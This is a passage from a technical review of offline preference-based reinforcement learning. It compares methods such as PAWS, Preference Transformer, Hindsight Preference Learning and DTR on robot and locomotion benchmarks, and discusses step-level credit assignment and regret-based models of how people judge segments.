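Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door or inserting a peg into a hole. They also tested it on four locomotion tasks, in which simulated bodies called Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d learn to move.

The recordings for each task came from four copies of a single policy, saved at different points while it trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each copy supplied a quarter of the data. On the door-opening task, the four copies succeeded in 2%, 41%, 83% and 100% of attempts. Taranovic and colleagues consider this spread realistic because people who operate a robot by remote control also differ in skill.

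The best of the four policies was also used to label the comparisons. In Soft Actor-Critic, the log-probability that an optimal policy gives to an action corresponds to the action's advantage, so the labels were based on the best policy's log-probabilities for the recorded actions. The correspondence is loose in practice: Hejna and colleagues compared several ways of estimating these advantages, including log-probabilities, and found that they disagreed, although they are equivalent in theory. All methods in the benchmark learned from the same kind of labels, so this affects how well the labels represent advantages more than it affects the ranking of the methods.

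The choice of data matters more for the ranking. A quarter of the segments came from the policy used as the judge, which succeeded in 95% of attempts on average across the ten manipulation tasks. A learner could therefore do very well by finding and imitating that policy's segments, without combining parts of different recordings, and weighting whole segments suits that approach.

Taranovic and colleagues compared PAWS with six other methods. Behaviour cloning imitates the recordings without weights. P-IQL and Preference Transformer both run Implicit Q-Learning on learned step values. Contrastive preference learning (CPL), which they tested with and without a KL term, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Inverse preference learning (IPL) also has no separate reward model. They left a seventh method, DPPO, out of the main results because it relies on a large extra set of unlabelled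 recordings, and it did worse than all the others without that set.

They ran every method on ten random seeds, with 50 comparisons and with 500. The policy made 25 attempts at each evaluation point. They averaged the results over eight neighbouring points and reported the highest average reached during training. The average success rates on the manipulation tasks were as follows.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
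|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| IPL | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| CPL with KL term | 42.1% | 67.3% |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS, Transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% |
| PAWS, perceptron | 50.8% | 78.3% |

With 500 comparisons, PAWS leads Preference Transformer by almost five points. This lead is unlikely to be due to chance, since twice its standard error is about 1.2 points if we combine the reported errors as though the tasks were independent. At least one version of PAWS had the highest success rate on seven of the ten tasks and tied for the highest on another. Its largest leads over the best competitor were 11 points for opening a door and 8 each for pushing an object back and sweeping one into a container. CPL did better than PAWS at pressing a button (87% against 84%) and opening a drawer (79% against 75%).

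With 50 comparisons, PAWS leads Preference Transformer by only 1.5 points in its Transformer version and 0.7 in its perceptron version. Even the larger lead is less than twice its standard error (about 2.6 points), so the data do not show a clear difference between the two methods. PAWS came first outright on five tasks, one of them by a single point, but did worse than behaviour cloning on three others. At opening a drawer, for example, its two versions succeeded in 44% and 40% of attempts, while behaviour cloning reached 54% and P-IQL 58%. The paper says PAWS beats all its competitors on most tasks with both amounts of data, but this is true only with 500 comparisons.

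Taranovic and colleagues also report that PAWS earned higher average returns on the manipulation tasks, but their table of returns is unreliable. It lists identical average returns for behaviour cloning and P-IQL on all ten tasks with 50 comparisons and on eight of them with 500. On peg insertion, one of those eight, the two methods' success rates were 48% and 78%. Copying errors are the most likely explanation for the identical returns.

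On the locomotion tasks, the measure is the average return per episode.

| Task | Comparisons | Best other method | PAWS, Transformer | PAWS, perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 50 | 567 (P-IQL) | 685 | 707 |
| Ant | 500 | 847 (P-IQL) | 850 | 882 |
| HalfCheetah | 50 | 1029 (P-IQL) | 1063 | 810 |
| HalfCheetah | 500 | 1118 (IPL) | 1483 | 1450 |
| Hopper | 50 | 500 (Preference Transformer) | 484 | 512 |
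| Hopper | 500 | 571 (P-IQL) | 563 | 637 |
| Walker2d | 50 | 167 (behaviour cloning) | 208 | 235 |
| Walker2d | 500 | 947 (P-IQL) | 997 | 1023 |

In every row, one version of PAWS has the highest return. The paper also states that both versions beat every other method on all four tasks with both amounts of data, but there are three exceptions. On HalfCheetah with 50 comparisons, the perceptron version did worse than every method except IPL. On Hopper, the Transformer version did slightly worse than Preference Transformer with 50 comparisons and worse than P-IQL with 500.

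Two features of the test may have favoured PAWS. First, Taranovic and colleagues took the other methods' settings from Hejna and colleagues, who had tuned them with 10,000 comparisons, at least 20 times as many as in this benchmark. Second, the test scores each method by its peak performance, a practice also taken from Hejna and colleagues, who acknowledge that this assumes one can stop training before the policy overfits. In practice, that requires trial runs that a purely offline learner does not have. Taranovic and colleagues list an evaluation interval of 250 training steps for PAWS and 5,000 for the others. If the training runs were equally long, PAWS had 20 times as many evaluations from which to take its peak, and noise raises the highest of many averages more than the highest of a few.

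The methods in the benchmark also differ in many ways besides whether they update on segments or steps. For instance, CPL has no utility model, and P-IQL estimates long-run values by bootstrapping. The benchmark therefore cannot show that consistency between training and use produced PAWS's lead, although PAWS also did better than versions of itself that weighted each step separately.

### Comparisons made by people

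All the labels so far came from a policy, but Taranovic and colleagues also asked ten people other than themselves to compare segments from the button and door tasks. For each task, each person watched 50 pairs of videos side by side and had to pick one from each pair, with no ties allowed. Each training run used one person's answers, so the variation across the ten runs reflects differences between people as well as between random seeds.

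On the door-opening task, the perceptron version of PAWS succeeded in 86.0% of attempts and the Transformer version in 82.2%. Preference Transformer reached 76.9%, IPL 76.2%, behaviour cloning 73.6%, P-IQL 64.0% and CPL 55.6%. The perceptron version's lead was significant against every method except Preference Transformer under a strict correction for the 24 statistical tests (Bonferroni). It was also significant against Preference Transformer under a more lenient correction (Benjamini-Hochberg).

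The button task gave a much weaker result. The Transformer version of PAWS succeeded in 57.2% of attempts, the perceptron version in 56.2% and Preference Transformer in 55.2%, each with a margin of error of 5.6 points. After the lenient correction, PAWS was significantly better only than behaviour cloning, which succeeded in 44.7%. According to the paper's text, the perceptron version had the highest success rate on both tasks, but on this one the Transformer version was a point ahead.

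It is hard to tell from these numbers whether people's labels are better or worse for learning than the policy's, because the recordings or some other part of the set-up must have changed along with the judges. Behaviour cloning, which in its plain form uses no labels, scored 24 points lower on the button task than in the main benchmark with 50 comparisons, and 26 points higher on the door task. The robots were still simulated, and Taranovic and colleagues list the lack of larger and noisier sets of human comparisons among the limits of their work.

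## The case for keeping step values and improving them

Weighting whole segments protects PAWS from errors in dividing a segment's score among its steps, but it also prevents PAWS from benefiting when the division is correct. In the two-step example, an agent with correct step values did better than PAWS by combining the good halves of two flawed segments. On this view, the remedy for bad step values is to improve them or to use an optimiser that tolerates their errors.

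Combining parts of different recordings, as that agent does, goes by the name of stitching, and long tasks need it most. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which applies offline learning to scheduling problems, gives the arithmetic. If the recorded behaviour picks at random among the available actions, the chance that it produces one particular trajectory is

$$P(\tau^*) = \prod_{t} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(s_t)|},$$

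where $|\mathcal{A}(s_t)|$ is the number of actions available in state $s_t$. With four options at each of 20 steps, that is about one in a trillion. A dataset of practical size will almost certainly lack the best trajectory, but it may contain many useful steps scattered over weak ones. An algorithm with good step values can then join the opening of one trajectory to the ending of another. It still can't judge an action that appears nowhere in the data.

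Stitching also requires the algorithm to pass value backwards, so that an early action gets credit for reaching a state from which a different trajectory did well. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, value-based methods can do this, while models trained to imitate recorded sequences do it less reliably. PAWS does not pass value backwards. Its policy may follow one segment up to some state and another from there on, but each segment's weight comes only from its own score.

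Segment comparisons often don't determine the values of single steps, and Taranovic and colleagues regard the values that training happens to reach as arbitrary. Improving these values therefore requires information from another source. Researchers have tried using assumptions about how people judge, models of the environment, and expert demonstrations.

### Learning which steps count

Kim and colleagues changed the rule for adding up step values. They argue that a few remarkable moments sway people's judgements, so a model should not count every step equally. Their Preference Transformer, whose rewards $\hat r_t$ depend on the steps so far, scores a segment of length $H$ by

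$$U(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{H}\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}.$$

Besides its reward, each step has two learned vectors, a query $q$ and a key $k$. The product $q_i \cdot k_t$ measures how relevant step $t$ is to step $i$, and the fraction turns these products into positive shares that sum to one. The weight $w_t$ is the average share that step $t$ receives. In one maze where a simulated ant had to reach a goal, the weights peaked when the ant turned towards the goal and when it flipped over, although nobody had marked those moments.

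The method drops these weights when it labels steps for the optimiser. This is itself a mismatch between training and use, because the comparisons constrain only the products $w_t\hat r_t$. Suppose two steps have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Rewards of 2 and 2 give the segment a score of 2, and so do rewards of 1 and 11. The 11 adds only 1.1 to the score, but the optimiser receives the full 11. Learned weights therefore increase the ambiguity in the step rewards.

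Putting the weights back would not be simple, because a step's weight depends on the whole segment, including later steps, whereas the method labels each step from a window that ends at that step. Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in reinforcement learning to future work.

An older approach comes from multiple-instance learning, in which a learner gets one label for a whole bag of items and must infer what each item contributed. In 2022, Early, Bewley and colleagues applied it to trajectories using an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step. Kim and colleagues adapted that network to comparisons, counting all steps equally, and tested it alongside their own model and a perceptron. They compared labels from people with labels from an oracle that always picks the segment with the higher true partial return. The table gives average scores, which for the robot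 arm are success rates.

| Tasks | Labels | Perceptron | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | people | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| Mazes | oracle | 26 | 39 | 50 | 59 |
| Locomotion | people | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Locomotion | oracle | 80 | 86 | 80 | 84 |
| Robot arm | people | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |
| Robot arm | oracle | 77 | 73 | 78 | 79 |

The oracle counts every step equally, so learned weights cannot help a model match its judgements. Preference Transformer still keeps its lead in the mazes under the oracle, probably because it uses history, which can indicate which way the ant has been moving. Kim and colleagues also trained a one-legged robot to do double backflips from 300 comparisons by people. The reward for this has to keep track of rotations, and a perceptron reward failed.

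The 22-point lead on locomotion with human labels comes mostly from a single dataset, on which Preference Transformer scored 85 and the perceptron 12. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained both models again with the same human labels. Preference Transformer then scored 77 on that dataset and the perceptron 64, and their averages over all four locomotion datasets were 81 and 78. One change was a final layer that kept the learned rewards from going negative. Without it, they report, performance fell severely on some of these tasks, where an episode ends when the robot falls, so negative rewards can encourage falling. Much of the apparent improvement in credit assignment may therefore have come from the undetermined additive constant in the learned rewards.

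Other researchers have found Preference Transformer worse than a perceptron. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained both on 200-step segments and used them to label episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In one 712-step episode, the perceptron's rewards followed the robot's jumps, landings and final fall. The Transformer's rewards barely reflected these events and repeated every 200 steps for most of the episode. They blame the mismatch between training and labelling lengths. They describe cutting long episodes into 200-step blocks. This resets the position codes at each cut, which would explain the repetition. The sliding window that Kim and colleagues used has no such cuts, so the result counts against labelling in blocks more than against the model.

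*PrefO2O* also uses a sliding window, but takes the score of the whole window as the reward for its last step. The model therefore scores inputs of the same length as those it was trained to rank. However, this blurs credit, because one good step can raise the reward at every later step whose window still contains it.

*PrefMoE* (2026) also uses a model that reads whole sequences but, unlike earlier work in this line, does not assume that all labels come from one coherent judge. It splits the reward model into several specialised parts, called experts, to allow for judges with different criteria. When judges disagree about what matters, a single set of step values may not fit all their answers, however well a method divides the totals among the steps.

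### Predicting what matters from the environment

Unlabelled recordings also contain information, because they show how the environment responds to actions. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) use this information to decide which steps deserve credit. They train a Transformer world model to predict the next state from the preceding states and actions. They then measure each step's importance, $\alpha_t$, by the attention weight the model gives it, averaged over the network's layers. They assume that the steps most useful for predicting the outcome also sum up what happened, and that a person judging the segment attends to the same steps.

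The reward network itself stays a plain function of one state and action. During training, Verma and Metcalf add up its rewards for a segment to get a predicted total $\hat G$, redistribute that total in proportion to importance, and penalise the network for deviating from the result:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t\,\hat G\big)^2,$$

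where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, $T$ the length of the segment and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a segment totals 3 and its three steps have importance 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their targets are 2.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The optimiser later uses the same network on the same kind of input, so the method adds no mismatch like the one from Preference Transformer's missing weights.

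The penalty constrains only how the total reward is divided among steps, so a network that gives every step a reward of zero satisfies it perfectly. This fits the finding that an agent learned nothing when Verma and Metcalf made $\lambda$ so large that the comparisons hardly counted.

They tested the method online on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and three locomotion tasks from another collection, with five random seeds. The baseline was PEBBLE, a standard online algorithm that their method builds on. Scores were scaled so that 1 means doing as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Their method averaged 0.66 on the arm tasks and 0.59 on locomotion, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for PEBBLE. In a window-opening task, their agents did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong.

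To check whether weighting steps by importance mattered, Verma and Metcalf also divided each total equally among the steps. This did about as well as PEBBLE and sometimes better, but worse than dividing by attention. Giving the reward network knowledge of the environment in a different way produced part of the same improvement. The attention weights therefore seem to carry useful information about the tasks' rewards. The experiments don't show that the weights match human attention, because all the labels came from an oracle that compared true returns without focusing on particular steps.

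Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that they assume the world model's attention matches human attention. This assumption can fail in either direction. A robot's brief bump against a person may leave no trace in later states, so nothing trains the world model to give it weight, even though a judge may care about little else. Dividing a segment's total among its steps by attention weight is also limited because the weights are never negative, so every step's target has the same sign as the total. If a segment contains one serious mistake but still has a positive total, the penalty pulls the mistake's reward upwards too.

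Gao, Fang and colleagues use unlabelled recordings differently. In their method, Hindsight Preference Learning, the reward for a step depends on what happened next. They begin with an example in which an agent chooses between a gamble and a safe action. The gamble leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, while the safe action always leads to a neutral state worth 0. The safe action is better on average. But in the four labelled comparisons, a lucky gamble beats the safe action twice and an unlucky gamble once, and the safe action beats an unlucky gamble once. The gamble appears in three winning segments and two losing ones, so a model that gives it the same reward whatever follows tends to raise that reward.

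Hindsight Preference Learning instead scores a segment by

$$U(\sigma) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t \mid z_t),$$

where $z_t$ is a compressed description of the next few steps. An encoder network produces $z_t$ from the recorded future. A second network learns from the unlabelled data to predict the distribution of $z$ from the current state and action alone. To label a step for the policy, the method draws 20 futures from that distribution and averages the rewards:

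$$r(s,a) \approx \frac{1}{20}\sum_{l=1}^{20} r(s,a \mid z^{(l)}).$$

The risky action then gets a high reward only when paired with a lucky future, and the average weights such futures at their true rate of 10%.

Gao, Fang and colleagues fitted both models to the four comparisons 500 times. Every fit predicted all four labels correctly, but the standard model gave the risky action a higher reward than the safe one in almost half of the runs. Their own model consistently favoured the safe action.

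Despite this result, an optimiser that adds up rewards would still reject the gamble. Suppose the learned totals are 4 for the lucky gamble, −4 for the unlucky one and 0 for the safe choice. If the standard model gives the risky action a reward of 1, the good and bad states get 3 and −5, and the gamble's long-run value is $1 + 0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times 5 = -3.2$. If it gives the action −1, the states get 5 and −3, and the value is again −3.2. Any other division of the same totals gives the same value, including the averaged rewards of Hindsight Preference Learning. Only an optimiser that uses the first step's value alone, as if it were an advantage, would choose the gamble. Gao, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may still find the best policy from the standard model's rewards, but expect it to do so more easily with theirs.

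Their benchmark gives some support for this. With human comparisons and Implicit Q-Learning as the optimiser, Hindsight Preference Learning averaged 90 on the four locomotion datasets, compared with 81 for Preference Transformer and 78 for the perceptron. Training on the true reward gave 100. The biggest gap was in a task where a simulated hand turns a pen.

| Task (data) | Copying preferred segments | Perceptron | Preference Transformer | Hindsight Preference Learning | True reward |
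|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen (human recordings) | 36 | 14 | 11 | 71 | 79 |
| Pen (partly cloned) | 31 | 14 | 12 | 33 | 83 |
| Locomotion (average of four) | 9 | 78 | 81 | 90 | 100 |

The results in the table give some support to both sides of the wider dispute. On the pen tasks, agents that simply copied the preferred segments did much better than those with ordinary step values, and on the partly cloned data they nearly matched Hindsight Preference Learning. On locomotion, copying failed because it could learn only from the few hundred segments that people had preferred, while step values let the other methods use the whole unlabelled dataset. Scores varied widely across the five random seeds, and the new method's score of 71 had a standard deviation of 23 points. On one of the locomotion datasets, the perceptron did better, by 70 to 64.

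Conditioning on the future does not by itself remove any ambiguity, because a reward with more inputs can divide a total in more ways. Averaging over futures settles the labels, and this assumes that the policies that made the recordings are a fair guide to what an action leads to. If most recorded arms that move towards a button then drift past it, the average will make the approach look poor, even though a better policy would go on to press the button. The method limits this risk by looking only a few steps ahead, five by default. Looking further usually improved results up to a point, after which they fluctuated and declined, probably because the encoder could no longer represent the longer future accurately.

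### Comparing steps with a demonstration

An expert demonstration offers more direct evidence about which steps matter. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, need only one. For each step in a labelled segment, their method searches the demonstration for the most similar state-action pair and measures the distance $d_t$ to it. It turns the distances into weights,

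$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-d_j/\tau)},$$

and fits the reward network to the weighted sum $\sum_t w_t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ with the usual loss. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour the closest steps. As it grows, the weights become equal and the method turns back into the standard one.

Gao, Shi and colleagues observe that the standard model's rewards are nearly flat. Within segments of a robot arm closing a box, a perceptron gave every step almost the same reward, although the true rewards varied widely. They argue that the loss stops pushing two segments apart once the better one is ahead, but the push fades gradually, from half its maximum at equal scores to 12% of it at a lead of 2. A simpler explanation is that the loss spreads the lead evenly across steps, so a lead of 3 over 64 steps amounts to less than 0.05 per step.

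With the demonstration's help, the learned rewards varied much more. In a task of unplugging a peg, Gao, Shi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the distributions of learned and true rewards. It was 0.48 for their method and 4.46 for the standard model. This measure ignores which step received which reward, so a model could do well on it even if it gave high rewards to the wrong steps. They also plotted rewards step by step for two tasks, which is better evidence, and their model followed the true reward closely in both.

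They then used Implicit Q-Learning to train all policies on eight Meta-World tasks, with five random seeds and labels from a scripted judge. One competing method, LiRE, learns from ranked lists of segments instead of pairs. Another, D-REX, also uses the demonstration and adds artificial comparisons in which the expert beats ordinary trajectories. The average success rates over the eight tasks were as follows.

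| Method | 100 comparisons | 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 34% | 39% |
| Perceptron | 45% | 42% |
| D-REX | 47% | 45% |
| LiRE | 54% | 56% |
| Search-based weighting | 62% | 69% |

Doubling the number of comparisons improved search-based weighting by seven points but did not improve the perceptron. Search-based weighting also uses a demonstration, which most of its competitors lack, so the fairest comparison is with D-REX. The demonstration was not enough by itself, since copying it succeeded in 18% of attempts at the box-closing task, while search-based weighting succeeded in 47% with 100 comparisons. With 200 comparisons made by people, the method reached 56% on that task, compared with 19% for Preference Transformer, and 70% on sweeping an object into a container, compared with 39%.

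The way the weights were used in training also affected the results. Gao, Shi and colleagues tried putting the same weights into a penalty that redistributes the predicted total, as Verma and Metcalf did. On three tasks with 200 comparisons, this version succeeded in 37%, 33% and 38% of attempts, while the weighted sum succeeded in 75%, 59% and 48%. They suspect that the penalty conflicts with the preference loss.

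This method assumes that the steps resembling the demonstration decided the comparison. That assumption fails when a task has several good solutions and the demonstration shows only one. An arm that reaches the goal from the other side stays far from every expert step, so the weights give little indication of which of its moves mattered. A step can also resemble the demonstration without affecting the comparison, as when good and bad attempts start in the same posture. As with Preference Transformer, the weights affect what the reward network learns but, as the paper describes the method, are not applied to the rewards the policy uses. A step with a tiny weight therefore still gets a reward that the comparisons barely constrained.

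Each of these methods relies on an assumption to choose among the step values that fit the comparisons. More feedback of the right kind could replace that assumption. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) assigns credit to each step from comparisons alone, without a reward model. But its agent learns online, so the method can't be used when the data are fixed.

### Protecting the policy from wrong step values

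Tu and colleagues accept that some step values will stay wrong and change the optimiser instead. They illustrate the danger of wrong values with a small problem in which an agent starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$, moves to $s_3$ or $s_4$, and finishes in $s_5$ or $s_6$. The data contain four trajectories. The true reward for moving from $s_4$ to $s_5$ is 2, but the reward model estimates it at 3. Suppose the other true rewards are 1 for $s_1 \to s_3$, 1.5 for $s_3 \to s_5$, 1 for $s_2 \to s_4$ and 0 for the remaining moves, and that the model estimates all of these correctly.

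| Path | In the data | True return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1, s_3, s_5$ | yes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $s_1, s_4, s_6$ | yes | 0 | 0 |
| $s_2, s_4, s_5$ | yes | 3 | 4 |
| $s_2, s_4, s_6$ | yes | 1 | 1 |
| $s_1, s_4, s_5$ | no | 2 | 3 |

The estimated returns rank the four recorded trajectories correctly, so no comparison between them would reveal the error. An agent in $s_1$ that learns values by bootstrapping estimates a return of 3 through $s_4$ and 2.5 through $s_3$. It picks $s_4$ and follows a stitched path that earns 2, although a recorded path from $s_1$ earns 2.5.

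A return-conditioned sequence model avoids this problem. The best-known example, Decision Transformer, learns to reproduce recorded actions, given the recent states and the return earned over the rest of each trajectory. To get good behaviour, one conditions it on a high return. From $s_1$, the recorded returns are 2.5 through $s_3$ and 0 through $s_4$, so the model chooses the action that leads to $s_3$. It still relies on learned step values, but it sums them along recorded trajectories.

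The same example shows that this caution can lead to missing a better path. If the move from $s_4$ to $s_5$ were truly worth 3, the four recorded trajectories would keep the same order, and an infallible judge would give the same answers. The stitched path would then be the best one from $s_1$, but the sequence model would miss it. Preferring recorded paths therefore means assuming, without evidence from those answers, that a surprisingly good stitched path is more likely to result from an error than to be a real improvement.

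Tu and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches in a method they call DTR. The policy is a Decision Transformer with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DT}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i Q(s_i, \hat a_i).$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DT}}$ penalises the policy for departing from the recorded actions and for mispredicting the recorded states. The other term rewards it for choosing actions $\hat a_i$ with high estimated long-run values. The coefficient $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows steadily during training, so the policy first learns to imitate good trajectories and only later to stitch. When the agent acts, the policy outputs one action for each of five target returns, from half to twice the highest return in the data, and the agent takes the action with the highest $Q$.

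DTR also rescales the rewards from each of three reward models, then averages them. A single model gave different steps very similar rewards, as Gao, Shi and colleagues also found. Rescaling only the average increased the differences between rewards but also the errors.

Tu and colleagues tested DTR on nine locomotion datasets and six in which a simulated hand handles a pen, a door or a hammer. Crowd workers supplied 2,000 comparisons for each dataset. FTB, the strongest earlier method, trains its policy on improved trajectories produced by a generative model.

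| Method | Locomotion | Hand tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer alone | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| Implicit Q-Learning | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| FTB | 77.4 | not tested |
| Sequence model and value learning, fixed mix | 78.3 | 41.1 |
| DTR | 82.9 | 49.1 |

On locomotion, the sequence model alone did worse than Implicit Q-Learning, so avoiding nearly all stitching hurt more than it helped there. Mixing in value learning with a fixed coefficient added almost 11 points, bringing the average to 78.3. The growing coefficient alone raised that to 80.3, the rescaled ensemble alone to 79.6, and the two together to 82.9. The ensemble also helped other optimisers. It raised TD3BC from 51.9 to 64.1, even though that algorithm's only protection against bad stitching is staying close to the recorded actions. Some of the damage from learned rewards therefore seems to come from their scale, not from how they are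 divided among steps.

None of these experiments measures how often a policy followed a wrongly stitched path, so they don't show directly that DTR works for the reason given in the toy problem. Tu and colleagues took the scores for Implicit Q-Learning on locomotion and for FTB from other papers. Another weakness is that all the datasets come from D4RL, where Gao, Shi and colleagues warn that agents can earn high returns even when trained on incorrect rewards. The warning also applies to the maze, locomotion and pen results of Kim and colleagues and of Gao, Fang and colleagues, though the large differences between reward models on the mazes and the pen show that rewards matter there.

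DTR did worse than its rivals on some datasets, and the possible reasons differ. On two of the three datasets for HalfCheetah, a running robot, an ensemble method with ordinary value learning beat it by 2 to 4 points. Tu and colleagues suggest that their Transformer's limited ability to stitch trajectories together may explain this. On the pen task with partly cloned data, the pure sequence model scored 105 and DTR 87, so even a little value learning may have hurt performance there.

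The best balance therefore varies between datasets. Tu and colleagues set the coefficient's maximum separately for different tasks, from 0.001 for opening a door with partly cloned data to 3 for one of the hopping datasets. Yang and colleagues list DTR among the remedies for over-optimising a learned reward, but its users must decide how far to trust that reward before they can see how the policy performs.

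## The case for training the policy directly on comparisons

The standard pipeline and PAWS both learn a score for behaviour and then train a policy on it. Other methods fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Whether this is possible depends on how people compare segments. If they prefer the segment that collects more reward, their answers describe rewards, and an algorithm must still find the actions that lead to them. Answers based on which segment contains the better decisions already indicate which actions to take.

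### Judging decisions instead of rewards

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* argues for the second view with an example from driving. In one segment, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the segment ends before it crashes. In the other, a car escapes the same crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return because the scrape lowers the second segment's return, but the researchers expect people to prefer the second.

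They propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When nothing is random, the regret of an $N$-step segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_1) - \left(\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t + V^*(s_{N+1})\right),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return an agent can get from state $s$. The first term is what the agent could have earned from its starting point. The bracket adds what it did earn to what it can still earn. Suppose each step costs 1 point until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, but the first segment has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

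Where outcomes are partly random, this formula would blame an agent for bad luck. The general definition therefore uses the advantages of the best policy, $A^*$:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} A^*(s_t, a_t), \qquad P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\text{regret}(\sigma^1) - \text{regret}(\sigma^2)\right)}.$$

The best action in a state has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative advantage. Buying an overpriced lottery ticket therefore adds regret even if the ticket wins.

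A judge who goes by regret gives more useful answers than one who goes by partial return. When comparing a safe action with a gamble, an infallible judge who goes by partial return gives the same ranking whether or not the gamble is worth taking. One who goes by regret ranks both outcomes of the gamble above the safe action if the gamble is the better decision, and below it otherwise. The researchers prove that when the judge goes by regret, comparisons of all possible segments of a given length determine which policies are best, even if the judge never errs. Segments made up entirely of best actions have zero regret and rank highest, so they reveal the best actions in every state.

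To find out how people judge segments, the researchers recruited 143 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid for rewards described in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and a move usually cost $1 or $2, depending on the road surface. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. The researchers dropped people who failed a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

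They then measured how well different models predicted answers held out from the fit. The last column converts each loss into the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to people's actual answers.

| Model of the judge | Loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

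The model in the last row gives separate weights to the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the final state. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the weight on the final state was 0.94 and the weight on the starting state was −0.53. In the regret model these would be 1 and −1, and in the partial-return model both would be zero. People therefore cared almost as much about where a segment led as about the reward within it, but they adjusted for a favourable start only about half as much as the regret model predicts.

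The differences in predictive accuracy are modest and would probably be smaller on randomly chosen pairs, because the researchers chose many pairs on which the two models disagree. The regret model also produced near-optimal policies more often when it learned from small batches of about 18 to 90 answers, but both models always produced them with batches of 181 or more. On 100 other maps with the same rewards, the researchers found no significant difference between the models.

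On the first 1,437 answers, the partial-return model led to a policy far worse than random moves, while the regret model led to a nearly perfect one. Those answers included no segments that ended early, which left the additive constant in the learned rewards undetermined. The partial-return model's failure came largely from this gap in the data rather than from how people judge, and the researchers collected a second round of answers to fill it.

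The participants knew the rewards, could see the whole map and judged three moves at a time. Judging 64 steps of a robot arm's movement is harder, and the regret model assumes that the person watching can recognise the best behaviour on sight. Learning a reward under the model also takes a lot of computation, because $V^*$ changes whenever the learned reward does. The researchers approximated $V^*$ with the values of 70 policies worked out in advance, which would be difficult in a complex task.

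### Why an advantage makes a risky reward

If people judge by regret, the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit approximates $A^*$, and a simpler option is to use that fit as the reward. Knox and colleagues showed that using the exact advantages as rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged. No policy can collect a total above zero, and an agent collects zero only by taking a best action at every step. This holds for any discount factor.

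The main pitfall is that a learned approximation rarely has a maximum of exactly zero in every state. Suppose the best action comes out at 0.5 in one room and −0.5 in another. These offsets don't help choose an action within either room, but an optimiser that adds up the values will still steer the agent into the first room to collect the extra 0.5, and away from the second. In the extreme case, the agent can repeat a loop forever to keep collecting positive values.

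Knox and colleagues tested this explanation by subtracting each state's highest learned value from all the values in that state. In 90 small grid worlds, treating the shifted values as rewards gave the same results as picking the highest-valued action in each state. They do not recommend the subtraction as a routine fix, because it could change which policies are best if people had in fact judged by partial return.

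The proper way to use an advantage function is to act greedily, which means picking the highest-valued action directly. Offsets between states don't affect the choice, and no further training is needed. Treating the values as rewards adds unnecessary computation and, in online learning, unnecessary trial and error. However, in another set of grid worlds, the standard algorithm Q-learning found good policies faster with the learned advantages as its reward than with the true reward, because an advantage already reflects an action's long-term consequences.

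Acting greedily also has risks. Errors on successive steps can cancel when an optimiser adds them up, as in the earlier example with the door, but a greedy agent acts on each step's value separately. And if people judge by partial return, the learned numbers are rewards, so a greedy agent takes a small reward now over a larger one later. In 100 simulated grid worlds, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* found that assuming partial return when the judge used regret did less damage than the opposite mistake. That experiment used the computationally demanding regret algorithm, not the greedy rule, but it helps explain why engineers have been able to use the standard assumption without serious trouble.

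### From advantages to a policy

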